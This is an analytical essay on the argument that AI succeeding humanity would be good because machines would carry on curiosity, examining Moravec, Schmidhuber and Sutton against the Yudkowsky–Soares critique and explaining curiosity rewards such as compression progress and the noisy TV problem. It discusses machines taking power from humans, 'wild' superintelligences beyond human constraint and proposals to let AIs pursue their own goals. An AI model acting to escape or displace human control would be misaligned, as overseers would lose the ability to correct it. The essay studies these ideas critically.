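# Whether advanced AI would carry on humanity's curiosity and exploration

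## The claim and the argument behind it

Some researchers in robotics and machine learning expect AI systems to take over from humans as the main power in the world, and they welcome the prospect. This is partly because they think machines will continue humanity's long effort to understand how the world works, do it better, and take it to parts of the universe that no human body could reach. The main proponents are the roboticist Hans Moravec; Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose laboratories developed a neural network that Google and Apple later built into their speech software; and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error.

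Schmidhuber summarised the argument in a 2017 Scientific American essay, *Falling Walls*. "Many curious AIs that invent their own goals will quickly improve themselves," he wrote. He predicted that they would fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and the rest of the reachable universe within billions, with humans playing no significant part. He said this was all right because human civilisation is one step in a much larger process, and the next step is comparable to the invention of life.

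The main critics are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. In an online companion piece, "Curiosity Isn't Convergent", they reply that a machine could learn everything it needs to without caring about discovery.

### Succession, and three claims about it

Here, succession means a future in which AI systems, not humans, hold most of the power and resources and decide what happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) emphasizes who decides. It notes that humanity has so far largely set its own goals, and it treats surrendering that role to AI as one of the things that could go wrong.

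The definition doesn't specify what happens to humans. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised a talk by Sutton in his newsletter, *Import AI 340* (2023). According to Clark, Sutton did not claim that the machines would kill anyone, and he thought humanity could have a "comfortable retirement" if people managed the transition with care. Others go much further. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a symposium on the subject in New York in September 2025, and in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) she described a researcher from a major AI company who was content for humans not to survive.

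People who talk about succession often conflate three claims: that it will happen, that nobody should resist it, and that it would be good. A person can believe any one of these without believing the others.

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gives a four-step argument that succession will happen: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. His conclusion covers technologically augmented humans as well as AI, but only AI is relevant here. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion but still did not feel reassured. He said that if people thought the next generation would be Nazis, they would worry about handing over power to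 it, even though Nazis were human. So Patel believes that succession is coming but is not a successionist, used below to mean someone who holds that succession would be good or should be welcomed.

The case against resistance can rest on separate grounds. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, doctoral student Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's write-up of a 2023 conference session for the University of Toronto, reports several that Sutton gave. According to Rifat, Sutton held that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and warned that systems held down in this way might one day assert themselves as humanity's successors anyway. Someone could agree with both points and still expect the resulting world to be worse than the present one.

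The three claims are easy to merge because a single sentence can express all of them. In the abstract for his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton wrote that one can see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", and that people should then embrace it. But inevitability is no reason to embrace something, since death has so far been inevitable too. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, describes a related move in which a speaker defends the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable, then proceeds as if this showed that the forms likely to arrive by default are good. Kulveit mostly discusses why successionist ideas spread and only briefly whether they are true, but this move is a reasoning error whoever makes it.

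The argument from curiosity belongs to the third claim. It is a reason to think a world run by machines would be good, or at least in one important respect.

### Rewards, exploration and two kinds of wanting

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those followed by a higher numerical reward. A squirrel learns in roughly this way when it digs in many places, finds nuts under one sort of tree and then goes to trees of that sort.

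The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. For a chess program, it might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The method doesn't require any particular reward, and Sutton told Patel that the choice is arbitrary. He also said he thinks part of the reward should come from the agent's growing understanding of its surroundings, which researchers call intrinsic reward.

In machine learning, exploration means choosing an action for what it may teach rather than for its expected immediate reward. A diner who has a favourite restaurant explores in this sense by trying the new place across the road in case it is better. In the ordinary sense, to explore is to go and find out what is there. A chess program can explore openings in the machine-learning sense without going anywhere. Exploration in the machine-learning sense has a natural stopping point. In the textbook problem that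 Yudkowsky and Soares describe, an agent faces a row of levers that pay out different rewards and doesn't have time to pull them all. It does best to sample some of them, then pull one good lever until time runs out.

The last distinction, between final and instrumental value, matters most. An agent wants something of final value for its own sake, and something of instrumental value only because it helps to get something else. Most people who open a car door want to get into the car and attach no value to the opening itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out how strange it would be to wish for a drug that made every opened car door a delight. Knowledge can have either kind of value. Two geologists might drill the same hillside, one because she loves rocks and the other because a mining company pays him to find copper. For months nobody could tell them apart by what they do, but when they find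 the copper, he packs up and she wants to keep drilling.

An agent's reward is not a safe guide to its final values. The reward is part of the training process, and a system rewarded for learning may not end up loving to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the wants of real AI systems to be complicated and only loosely related to what the systems were trained for. They allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might acquire lasting drives related to information, but they doubt that those drives would look much like human curiosity.

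### The argument in five premises

The argument below is a reconstruction from essays, talks and interviews. Different people defend different parts of it, and no single author states the whole.

1. Machines will come to hold most of the power in the world.
2. Machines capable enough to do so must investigate the world.
3. They will investigate it for its own sake, and they will go on doing so.
4. Their investigation will extend across the cosmos.
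5. Investigation of that kind is what was best in humanity, so the machines will be carrying on what was best in humanity.

The first four claims are predictions, and the fifth is mostly a value judgement. Together they give a reason to welcome succession, but someone could accept all five and still think that the loss of human control, or of human beings, outweighs the gain.

The premise about power is open to doubt. At the Toronto session that Rifat reported, the speakers agreed that history contains unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter, which is hard to reconcile with the word "inevitable". But the premise can be granted for the sake of argument, because the argument from curiosity concerns what machines would do with power once they had it.

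Both camps agree that capable machines must investigate. Sutton argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. When Patel gave the example of a person in a new job, who has to learn what the clients want and how the company works, Sutton replied that nobody could have put in all of that knowledge beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that a mind has to look into things it does not yet understand if it is to predict and steer the world. The premise would be false if a machine could gain and keep power using only knowledge that others had already gathered.

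The camps disagree about whether machines will value investigation for its own sake. Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on what he calls artificial curiosity, in systems that are rewarded for inventing and solving new problems, and his essay in Scientific American extrapolates from such systems to the AIs of the far future. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would more probably calculate the value of information, meaning how much it can expect learning something before it acts to advance its other goals. It would then investigate a great deal, as the copper geologist does. The premise is false if machines seek knowledge only to serve other goals, or if they start out loving discovery and later lose that love or replace it with something more efficient.

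The premise that machines would "go on doing so" requires that some new question always takes the place of the old one, but proponents don't have to claim that machines would stay interested in any one thing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, Schmidhuber himself predicted that AIs will at first be fascinated by life and will lose interest once they understand it, as people do with things they have understood.

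This premise also has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that advanced machines will love discovery whatever their builders do, and the weak reading is that they will love it if their builders take care to make them so. Sutton's remark that reward *should* include a part for understanding is a recommendation to designers, so it supports only the weak reading. Even Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle have humanlike values if its designers knew how to give it them, but they deny that developers racing to build ever smarter systems are likely to hit on such an AI by luck. The strong reading would be a reason to welcome succession in general, whereas the weak reading is a reason to welcome succession by certain machines and to worry about all the others.

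The proponents' stated reasons for expecting AI to expand into space have more to do with resources than with discovery. Schmidhuber notes in *Scientific American* that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitable robots, and that the Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he said AIs will realise that most resources are in space. This explains why machines might expand but not why they would study what they find, although Schmidhuber also expects the new opportunities in space to attract most of them. Sutton came closer to linking travel with learning when he asked, in conversation with Patel, whether an AI with extra computing power should enlarge its own mind or send a copy to the other side of the planet to learn something and report back. The premise is false if the machines stay close to home, or if they spread without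 trying to find out anything new.

The fifth and final premise contains two claims, one about what was best in humanity and one about what it takes to carry that on. Sutton offers some support for both. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves, that building intelligence is a success in that project, and that whether to regard the results as "our offspring" is a choice. Moravec called such machines "mind children", in a passage that Kulveit quotes. The researcher who spoke to Samuel for Vox said that AIs learn from human text, so in some sense the human spirit survives in them. None of these reasons is quite what the premise requires. The premise is that the machines carry something on because of what they do, but descent from humans and training on human writing would make them humanity's heirs even if they were incurious.

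What advanced AIs do might also resemble human inquiry only from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares divide human curiosity into an impulse to investigate new things, enjoyment of following that impulse, and approval of that enjoyment, even in a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the rubbish. They also imagine an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It might do a good job of surveying every star it could reach, because it needs the metal. The fifth premise is false if the best of humanity was something other than finding things out, or if it was a part of human curiosity that the machines' investigations would lack.

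## What Moravec, Schmidhuber and Sutton say

Of the three main proponents, only Schmidhuber bases his case mainly on the machines' own curiosity. Moravec welcomes intelligent machines mainly because he regards them as humanity's children, who will inherit its culture and then outgrow it. Sutton thinks nobody can prevent succession, and he is proud that humans are learning enough about intelligence to build it.

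### Hans Moravec

Moravec came to these ideas through building robots. He spent most of the 1970s trying to get one to cross a room, and by 1979 his machine succeeded three times out of four, taking five hours to travel 90 feet. Platt writes in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile, that Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace humans as the dominant form of life.

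Moravec had already made the case in *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit culture as well as genes. They store that culture in their heads, in libraries and increasingly in computers, but so far it has needed living people to sustain it. Moravec expected machines to become able to maintain, copy and improve themselves. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". He wrote bluntly of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

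This explains how machines might carry human culture forward, but not what they would want to do with it. A machine could store human culture, as a library does, without wanting to add to it. Moravec came closer to discussing discovery when he described the book's aim, using the biologist Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker. He wrote that humans have gained partial sight and should use it to steer evolution towards better sight, and that "new worlds may then reveal themselves". But by sight he meant foresight, the ability to choose a distant goal and accept losses on the way to it, and an agent can have excellent foresight without being interested in new worlds.

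Moravec also thought humans are poorly suited to science. He told Platt that people need years of unnatural training to do it at all, and live just long enough to start working things out before their brains decline. Machines without those limits could presumably do more science than people. Whether they would choose to depends on where their motives come from.

Moravec gave his fullest account of machine motives in two essays, *The Age of Robots* (1993) and *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). He predicted four generations of robots, one per decade from 2000 to 2040. The first generation would follow fixed programs. The second would learn from reward and punishment, the third by rehearsing tasks in a simulated world, and the fourth by reasoning about that world. From the second generation on, each robot would contain what he called conditioning modules, small programs that make it more or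 less likely to repeat what it has just done. These modules would define the robot's likes and dislikes.

Moravec's examples of such modules are practical. One discourages a robot that has bumped into something, and another encourages a robot that has finished a job quickly. In a later essay he added a reward for keeping the batteries charged. None of his examples rewards a robot for finding something out. He did imagine third-generation robots using their spare time to replay past experiences and try variations on them, which sounds a little like play, but the benefit he mentioned was better performance at work.

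Research has a large place in these essays, for commercial reasons. Moravec expected fully automated companies to pay heavy taxes to support a retired human population, and to compete for jaded customers. To survive, they would have to keep inventing products, so they would run automated laboratories far faster and more thorough than human ones. His list of products included "answers to satisfy any curiosity", by which he meant the curiosity of human customers, which the companies would satisfy because they were paid to.

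Moravec's best reason for expecting machines to value discovery is that they would learn this from people. He told Platt that robots would learn everything they know from humans, and that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". Moravec (1999) similarly wrote in *Robot* of machines that would "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". If machines take on human goals in general, they might take on curiosity too.

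They might also take on the rest without the curiosity, since people have many goals and Moravec did not explain why this one would be passed on. His remark to Platt was also about robots "still in our thrall", whose programs humans would still be writing. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people would create to protect and support humanity for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraints. He wrote that the future belongs to the wild ones, and that the available tools for predicting what they will do are totally inadequate. So he could describe the tame machines' goals with some confidence, but he did not expect those machines to matter in the end.

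In the 1994 essay, Moravec did offer a reason why even wild machines might keep some inherited values. He argued that a mind which constantly redesigns itself cannot foresee all the effects of changing its basic principles, so it would be wise to change them rarely, as a country does with its constitution. Machines with a human past might stay decent for this reason, and also because a good reputation is valuable to anything that lives a very long time. But he thought natural selection would still determine which constitutions spread. He listed wanderlust, along with aggressiveness, fecundity, generosity and contentment, as a trait whose long-term effects would be hard to foresee. Wanderlust is the closest of these to curiosity, and Moravec gave no reason to think it would win out over contentment.

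Moravec's clearest prediction about what the machines will find interesting concerns human history. "We are their past," he told Platt, and he expected them to be interested in people for the same reason that people are interested in the origins of life on Earth. He thought they would be able to reconstruct human civilisation down to the atom by tracing events backwards, that this would take very little of their resources, and that they would do it many times. Many people never think about the origins of life, so the analogy is with human scientists in particular, and it works only if the machines share those scientists' curiosity.

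Moravec's most striking passage on the wider universe is an excerpt from *The Age of Mind*, a book he was then writing, which Blair printed in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. In it, an expanding sphere of machine intelligence recreates inside itself "everything of interest it encounters, memorizing the old universe as it consumes it". Astronomical oddities, geological wonders, old Voyager spacecraft and whole alien biospheres carry on as simulations. These machines notice what they encounter, but the excerpt is about keeping a record, which they could do without being curious about what they record. In the interview itself, Moravec said that machines in the crowded interior of this sphere would compete by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours. That gives them a use for interesting ideas, but they could still care only about winning.

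Moravec welcomed all this for reasons that do not depend on the machines being curious. In 2000 he called them "ourselves in more potent form" and humanity's best chance of a long-term future. He concluded that people should give the machines every advantage and bow out when people had nothing more to contribute. He had told Platt that humans as they are would eventually face a comet, a change in the climate or some other disaster they could not cope with. He also found the alternative dull, and asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

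The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose described some of its ideas as "horrific". Platt liked Moravec, but wondered which had come first, the wish to become more than human or the proof that it was a good idea. The same question applies to curiosity. Moravec said that his purpose was to push things towards "expanded possibilities", but he never showed that the machines would want this too.

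### Jürgen Schmidhuber

In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a public lecture, Schmidhuber (2024) recalled that as a teenager in the 1970s he wanted to be a physicist like Einstein and solve the mysteries of the universe. He then decided that it would matter more to build an artificial scientist that became much smarter than he was, so that it could solve the mysteries and he could retire. His mother told him he was crazy, as did his fellow students in the 1980s.

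The machines would therefore be taking over Schmidhuber's own inquiry, and his method for motivating them is artificial curiosity. The speech and translation software that made his laboratories' work famous learns from examples supplied by people. In *Scientific American*, he said that this is not enough for an AI that must solve all kinds of problems in unfamiliar surroundings. He compares artificially curious systems to babies, who learn by trying things to see what happens, mostly on their own initiative, rather than by downloading all the data from Facebook.

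In the lecture he concluded from this that AIs that people do not give the freedom to set their own goals "are not going to become as smart" as those that have it.

The claim has a sensible argument behind it. A machine that only imitates its teachers can learn only what they thought to show it. To learn more, it has to try things that nobody has tried. Nobody can list those things in advance, so the machine has to choose them itself, and it will learn less if it isn't allowed to.

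But setting one's own goals can mean either choosing what to try next or choosing what to want in the end. A researcher hired to find a malaria vaccine chooses her own experiments, and may be very inventive about it, without choosing the aim. The argument about imitation shows that a clever machine needs her sort of freedom, but not that it also needs to pick its own final values.

Two of Schmidhuber's own examples in the lecture fit the malaria researcher well. In one, a neural network learns to predict the results of chemical reactions. Researchers then run it backwards to find an experiment that would produce a substance twice as good as any known one at taking carbon dioxide out of the air. If the experiment fails, its result becomes a new training example. The network gets better at chemistry by suggesting experiments, but people set the aim throughout.

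His other example is a robot with sensors for pain and reward. Its designers give it one objective, to get as much pleasure and as little pain as possible over its lifetime. It works out for itself that it should go to the charging station when its battery is low and steer round the furniture on the way. The robot can choose much of what it does, but it can't choose what counts as success. Babies are in much the same position, because they invent their own experiments but didn't decide that hunger would be unpleasant.

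Schmidhuber's artificially curious systems likewise seek out new problems because he chose to reward them for it. This is good evidence that designers can try to build curiosity into a machine, which supports the weak reading of the third premise.

His claim about intelligence could lead to the strong reading if one added a step about competition. If curious machines become smarter than incurious ones, and the smartest machines come to dominate, then curious machines will dominate even if most developers never try to build them. But the curiosity has to be of the right kind. If machines become smarter by choosing their own experiments, competition will favour those that experiment well, including those that do so purely to get something else.

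In Scientific American, Schmidhuber expected a great variety of AIs with "partially conflicting (and quickly evolving) utility functions", each trying to survive among competitors. A utility function is a numerical measure of how much an agent wants each possible outcome. With such varied functions, some AIs would presumably want knowledge for its own sake and others would want something else. He says little about which kind would come to own most of the galaxy.

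In the 2024 lecture, Schmidhuber again said that the machines would move into space for its resources, which they would use to build more and bigger AIs. When an audience member asked at the end how he would like to be remembered, he said he would bet that future AI scientists, "just like human scientists", would be "super interested" in how they had emerged from human civilisation. He added that only specialist historians among them would care about details such as who had published what and when. Moravec had made nearly the same prediction to Platt almost thirty years earlier, also comparing the machines to human scientists.

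Schmidhuber values succession as a stage in the universe's progress towards greater complexity and, unlike Moravec, appeals little to family feeling. In 2024 he said his long-term hope is that AI will expand and "make the entire cosmos intelligent". In a 2017 speech reported by TelecomTV, he even said that the universe wants this. Taken literally, that claim can't justify anything, because there is no sign that the universe wants one future more than another.

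Complexity also differs from discovery. A rainforest was complex long before anyone studied it. If complexity is what matters, curiosity is valuable only as a way of producing more of it, and an incurious civilisation of sufficiently intricate machines would be just as good. Schmidhuber gives a much more detailed account than Moravec of how machines might come to love discovery, but he makes little use of it in explaining why succession would be good.

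He also does not expect humans to take part for long. He thinks people who copied their minds into computers to join the machines would have to change beyond recognition to keep up. The rest would stay behind and keep inventing what he calls luxury jobs, which nobody needs for survival and which mostly involve dealing with other people. He does not think they would mind knowing that smarter beings were busy elsewhere.

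### Richard Sutton

Sutton has spoken about succession in talks and interviews since 2023. In September 2025, he gave Patel his four-step argument that it will happen.

The first step in Sutton's argument, that nobody can impose a single view of how the world should be run, is meant to rule out a collective decision to stop AI research. A world government could forbid the research, but there isn't one, so Sutton assumes that somebody will carry on. Schmidhuber takes a similar view, and said in his lecture that there is no "us", only eight billion different opinions. But governments can agree on one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, governments with very different politics agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Restricting AI research may be far harder, but showing that requires evidence about AI, not just the absence of a world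 government.

The conclusion depends heavily on the last step, which connects intelligence with power. The history of humans and other animals gives that connection some support. It is much weaker within human societies, and few countries are led by their most intelligent people. Sutton might reply that the gap between humans and superintelligent machines would be more like the gap between humans and squirrels. But the machines would gain power from that gap only if they had their own aims and the freedom to pursue them, and the four steps include neither condition.

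Sutton's four-step argument includes no claim about what the machines would care about, so it could hold whether or not they were curious. He acknowledged as much to Patel when he said that succession could turn out well, less well or badly.

Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate, and the main one concerns human curiosity. At a conference in Edmonton, he said people shouldn't think of AI as new and alien, because it continues philosophers' long effort to understand human intelligence (BetaKit, *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, 2025).

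Building intelligence would be a great human success in the ancient project of understanding the mind. Virologists who assemble a working virus from scratch have shown that they understand viruses very well, but nobody thinks the virus shares their interest. Similarly, people could complete the project of understanding the mind by building a mind that had no interest in it.

For his other main reason, Sutton takes what he calls the point of view of the universe. He divides its history into four great stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed beings. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child while knowing nothing about brains. Designers, by contrast, understand what they make and so can change it, and designed AIs would go on to design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud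 to bring about the transition to designed beings, and BetaKit reports him saying that this is part of their role in the universe.

Present systems do not fit the description well. Patel worried about handing power to entities that people don't fully understand, and earlier in the same interview Sutton had complained that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are so complex that nobody really knows what information they have absorbed. The age of design therefore requires a kind of AI that Sutton thinks researchers have not yet built. If they build it, they could choose whether to make their machines curious, which again supports only the weak reading.

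Sutton comes closest to predicting curious machines when he talks about learning. He told Patel that the problem of intelligence is "to understand your world", and that an agent should learn from everything it senses and not only from its rewards. Such an agent would learn to predict the results of its actions and keep correcting its predictions for as long as it runs. It could still learn a great deal about something without being interested in it, as commuters do about trains. Sutton calls having a goal the essence of intelligence, but he does not say that the goal must be knowledge.

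In Singapore in June 2025, Sutton showed his audience a video of a baby crawling excitedly round a play area and examining toys. According to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report of the talk by NUS, the host university, his point was that babies create new knowledge through experience, whereas chatbots that learn from human text do not. He may well hope that future machines will share the baby's excitement, but he did not predict this to Patel, and no such prediction by him appears in the published accounts of his talks in Toronto, Edmonton and Singapore or in the abstract of his February 2026 lecture in Los Angeles. In that abstract he made a claim about ability, that AI which learns from experience will be more powerful because it "can continually learn new knowledge".

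Sutton also sees a reason for machines to be careful about what they learn. When he and Patel discussed an AI that sends out copies of itself to study distant things, he warned that what the copies bring back could contain viruses or hidden goals. If the AI absorbed everything a copy had learned about Indonesia, the new material might change it or take it over. The AI might still want to know about Indonesia, but it would have to weigh that against the risk of no longer being itself.

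Both in Edmonton and in the 2026 abstract, Sutton called on people to meet AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The adventure he means is people's experience of living through the change, and he is not describing how the machines will feel about the universe.

Sutton's confidence that the change will be good seems to vary. The Singapore report quotes him as calling the outcome an "unalloyed good", but three months later he told Patel that bad outcomes were possible. He also said in Singapore that AIs will respond to the world they grow up in, and will not cooperate if that world makes cooperation irrational. On this view, a good succession depends partly on how people behave first. He is also open to change partly because he has a low opinion of the present, which he described to Patel as "pretty bad".

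Like Schmidhuber, Sutton wants at least some AIs to be free to have their own goals, but his reasons are moral and political. Rifat reports that at the Toronto session in 2023, Sutton called it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones and suggested treating some AI systems, though not self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools. In his later talks he compared efforts to control AI with efforts to control people, and argued that both come from fear and get in the way of cooperation. If he is right, people should perhaps let such machines pursue whatever goals they like, which might or might not include discovery.

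### Where each man stands on the premises

All three expect machines to gain most of the power. The table shows how far each man supports the remaining premises. "Implies" means that he does not state the premise outright, but his other claims suggest it.

| Premise | Moravec | Schmidhuber | Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable machines must investigate the world | Implies it: competition forces robot companies to do research | Asserts it: AIs that cannot set their own goals and experiments stay less intelligent | Asserts it: the world is too big to teach in advance, so machines must keep learning |
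| They will investigate it for its own sake | Implies it: machines learn their goals and values from humans | Asserts it of artificially curious AIs, but expects other AIs to have other goals | Leaves it out as a prediction, but recommends rewarding machines for understanding |
| They will go on doing so | Leaves it out: natural selection decides which traits last | Implies it: curious AIs keep inventing new problems | Leaves it out: he expects continual learning, which need not be for its own sake |
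| Their investigation will extend across the cosmos | Asserts the expansion and implies the investigation | Asserts the expansion and implies the investigation | Leaves it out |
| Such investigation was what was best in humanity, and the machines carry it on | Implies that machines continue humanity, but through descent, culture and values in general | Leaves it out: he values growing complexity and intelligence | Implies that understanding the mind is among humanity's great achievements, but the people who achieve it are human |

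## Curiosity as a reward a machine can compute

In Schmidhuber's artificially curious systems, a program scores how interesting each experience was, and the agent learns to seek experiences with high scores. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said he was proud of understanding "how to implement curiosity". He and others have tried many formulas for the score. The choice matters because an agent learns to pursue whatever the formula rewards, and some formulas that appear to reward curiosity actually reward something else.

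### Reward for failed predictions

Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, has two neural networks, which are programs containing many adjustable numbers that training changes little by little. The controller chooses the agent's actions, and the world model predicts what the agent's sensors will report after each one. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes how the two are trained. After the agent acts, the system compares the prediction with what the sensors report. Training adjusts the world model to make its prediction error smaller. The controller's reward is the size of that same error, so it gains what the world model loses, and training pushes it towards actions that make the error larger.

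A robot with this design might push a cup off a kitchen table. The first time, its world model does not predict that the cup will smash, so the error is large and the controller gets a large reward. After a few more cups, the world model predicts the smash accurately and the reward disappears, so the controller has to find something else, such as the taps. The robot keeps moving on to things it cannot yet predict, even though nobody has given it a task.

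This works only if the world model improves wherever it is inaccurate. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) admitted that his early design had relied on this assumption, which he called optimistic.

### The noisy TV

Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen and finds a television showing static. Every frame is random, so the world model can never learn to predict the next one, and both the error and the reward stay high. As the rest of the house becomes predictable and yields less reward, the robot gets the most reward by sitting in front of the television forever.

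Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, though anything unpredictable can cause it, including a coin that the robot can keep tossing. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. A prediction can fail because the agent doesn't know enough, in which case more experience would help, or because the outcome is a matter of chance, in which case nothing would. An agent rewarded for prediction error gets the same reward either way. It is also rewarded for watching anything too complicated for its world model to learn, so a robot too simple to understand chess might watch chess forever.

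*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that had to cross a virtual maze of nine rooms to reach a goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never got there in any trial, but those also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. These agents still had the reward for reaching the goal to draw them away from the screen, which an agent rewarded only for prediction error would not have.

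This technical problem also matters for the argument about succession, because an AI that wanted only to be surprised would have little reason to study the galaxy. It could build a large random number generator and watch its output instead.

### Compression progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the controller when the world model improves, instead of when it makes errors. Static then gives no reward because the model's errors never shrink, and neither does anything the agent already understands, because few or no errors remain. The reward comes from things the agent does not yet understand but can learn.

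He later restated this in terms of compression, which means rewriting data in fewer bits without losing any of it. Prediction makes compression possible. If an agent can predict most of what it sees, it needs to record only the rule it used and the cases where the rule failed. Newton's law of gravity takes a few symbols to write down, and it greatly shortens the description of every falling apple that anyone has observed. Schmidhuber's measure of interest, compression progress, is the number of bits that learning saves:

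*reward = bits needed to encode the history before learning − bits needed to encode the same history after learning*

Both counts must cover the same history, or the count would change merely because new data had arrived. Each count must also include the rule itself. Otherwise an agent could copy all its data into the "rule" and appear to have compressed it to nothing.

An agent that has recorded 1,000 bits without yet noticing a pattern needs 1,000 bits to store them. If the sequence is 010101 and so on, the agent may discover that it can store "repeat 01 five hundred times" instead, which takes perhaps 20 bits, depending on the language it uses. Its reward is the number of bits saved, about 980. If the sequence continues in the same way, the agent has nothing more to learn from it and gets no further reward. An agent that worked out the rule in stages would get the same total reward, spread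 over those stages.

If the 1,000 bits come from tossing a coin, the agent needs 1,000 bits to store them both before and after studying them, so it gets no reward. If it instead got one point for every wrong prediction, it would guess wrong about half the time, collecting about 500 points and another 500 for every further 1,000 tosses. The table adds a mixed case, in which every second bit is a 1 and the rest are random.

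| Sequence | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward for compression progress | Reward for wrong predictions, per further 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 1,000 | about 20 | about 980, once | 0 |
| Every second bit is 1, the rest random | 1,000 | about 520 | about 480, once | about 250 |
| Random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | about 500 |

Schmidhuber's examples of boredom are a dark room and a screen of white noise. The agent can soon compress the data from a camera in the dark almost completely, and it can't compress the white noise at all. In both cases, it soon has no more progress to make.

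How interesting something is therefore depends on the agent observing it. The digits of pi look random to an agent that can only count how often each digit follows another, so it would find them as dull as static. But a short program can calculate them, and an agent capable of finding that program would get a large reward for doing so. Two AIs with the same reward formula but different abilities could study different things, and they wouldn't necessarily share people's interests.

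Schmidhuber thinks the formula describes people fairly well. He says people tire of a song they have just heard ten times, but also dislike one so unfamiliar that it sounds like noise. When he taught himself to juggle, he saw in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. He applies the same idea to art, jokes and science. If he is right, a machine with this reward would share a motive with human scientists. But his evidence in that paper was mostly anecdotal, and he proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy themselves most when their predictions are improving fastest.

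### Machines that choose their own questions

In the 1990 design, the world model had to predict every detail of what the agent would sense next. A human scientist usually asks something narrower, such as whether a liquid will turn blue. In 1997, Schmidhuber built a system in which two programs proposed computational experiments and bet on the results. One might bet, for example, that a certain storage cell would contain the number 5 when a program stopped running. The winner gained a point and the loser lost one, so each did best by finding experiments whose results the other would predict wrongly.

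Herrmann and colleagues built on this in 2022. Their controller designed small neural networks that each ran an experiment with a yes-or-no result, which a world model predicted beforehand. In one test, the agent moved through a flat space where invisible forces pushed it around. Each step slightly reduced its reward, which favoured short experiments. They reported that the self-invented experiments led to effective exploration. In another test, the controller was rewarded for what the world model learned from pure thought experiments, and experiments that were interesting at first could become boring later.

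PowerPlay, a framework Schmidhuber introduced in 2011, goes furthest in this direction. It searches for the simplest problem that the agent cannot yet solve but can quickly learn to solve without forgetting how to solve earlier ones. It adds that problem and its solution to the agent's repertoire, then searches again. Each new solution can build on the old ones, so the agent's abilities can keep growing without anyone setting it a task.

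PowerPlay is probably the closest of these systems to the AIs in Schmidhuber's predictions, though its designers still chose the rule for picking problems. That rule favours the problem the agent can solve soonest, regardless of importance, so a puzzle about the contents of a storage cell could come before one about the origin of galaxies. A civilisation of such machines might spend a very long time on puzzles that no human would care about.

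### Curious agents in video games

Measuring compression progress takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to keep re-encoding its whole history to see whether it has improved. The reward may also arrive long after the action that earned it, which makes it hard for the agent to tell what it did right. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a practical way to measure learning progress. They went back to rewarding prediction error and tried to stop the agent from predicting things that don't matter.

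Their curiosity module first trains a network to guess an action from the views before and after it. To do this well, the network has to represent whatever the agent's actions change, such as the position of a wall as the agent turns, but it can ignore leaves blowing in the background. A second network predicts the first network's simplified description of the view after the next action. The agent's reward is proportional to the squared difference between the predicted description and the actual one.

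The researchers tested the module in the shooting game *Doom*, on a map of nine rooms with a vest hidden in one of them. The agent got one point for finding the vest and nothing for anything else. Starting 270 steps from the vest, an agent without the module scored 0% and an agent with it scored 100%. A rival method that rewards information gain scored 46%, but it used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison is rough. Starting 350 steps away, the agent without the module never succeeded, and the agent with it got a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since each method was run only three times.

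With the module, the agent still achieved a perfect score on the 270-step task when the researchers replaced 40% of its view with white noise. A version that predicted raw pixels did much worse with the noise than without it. But the agent couldn't control this noise. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and let the agent change the channel, so its own action caused the unpredictable change. The television drastically slowed learning even when they used the same kind of simplified description.

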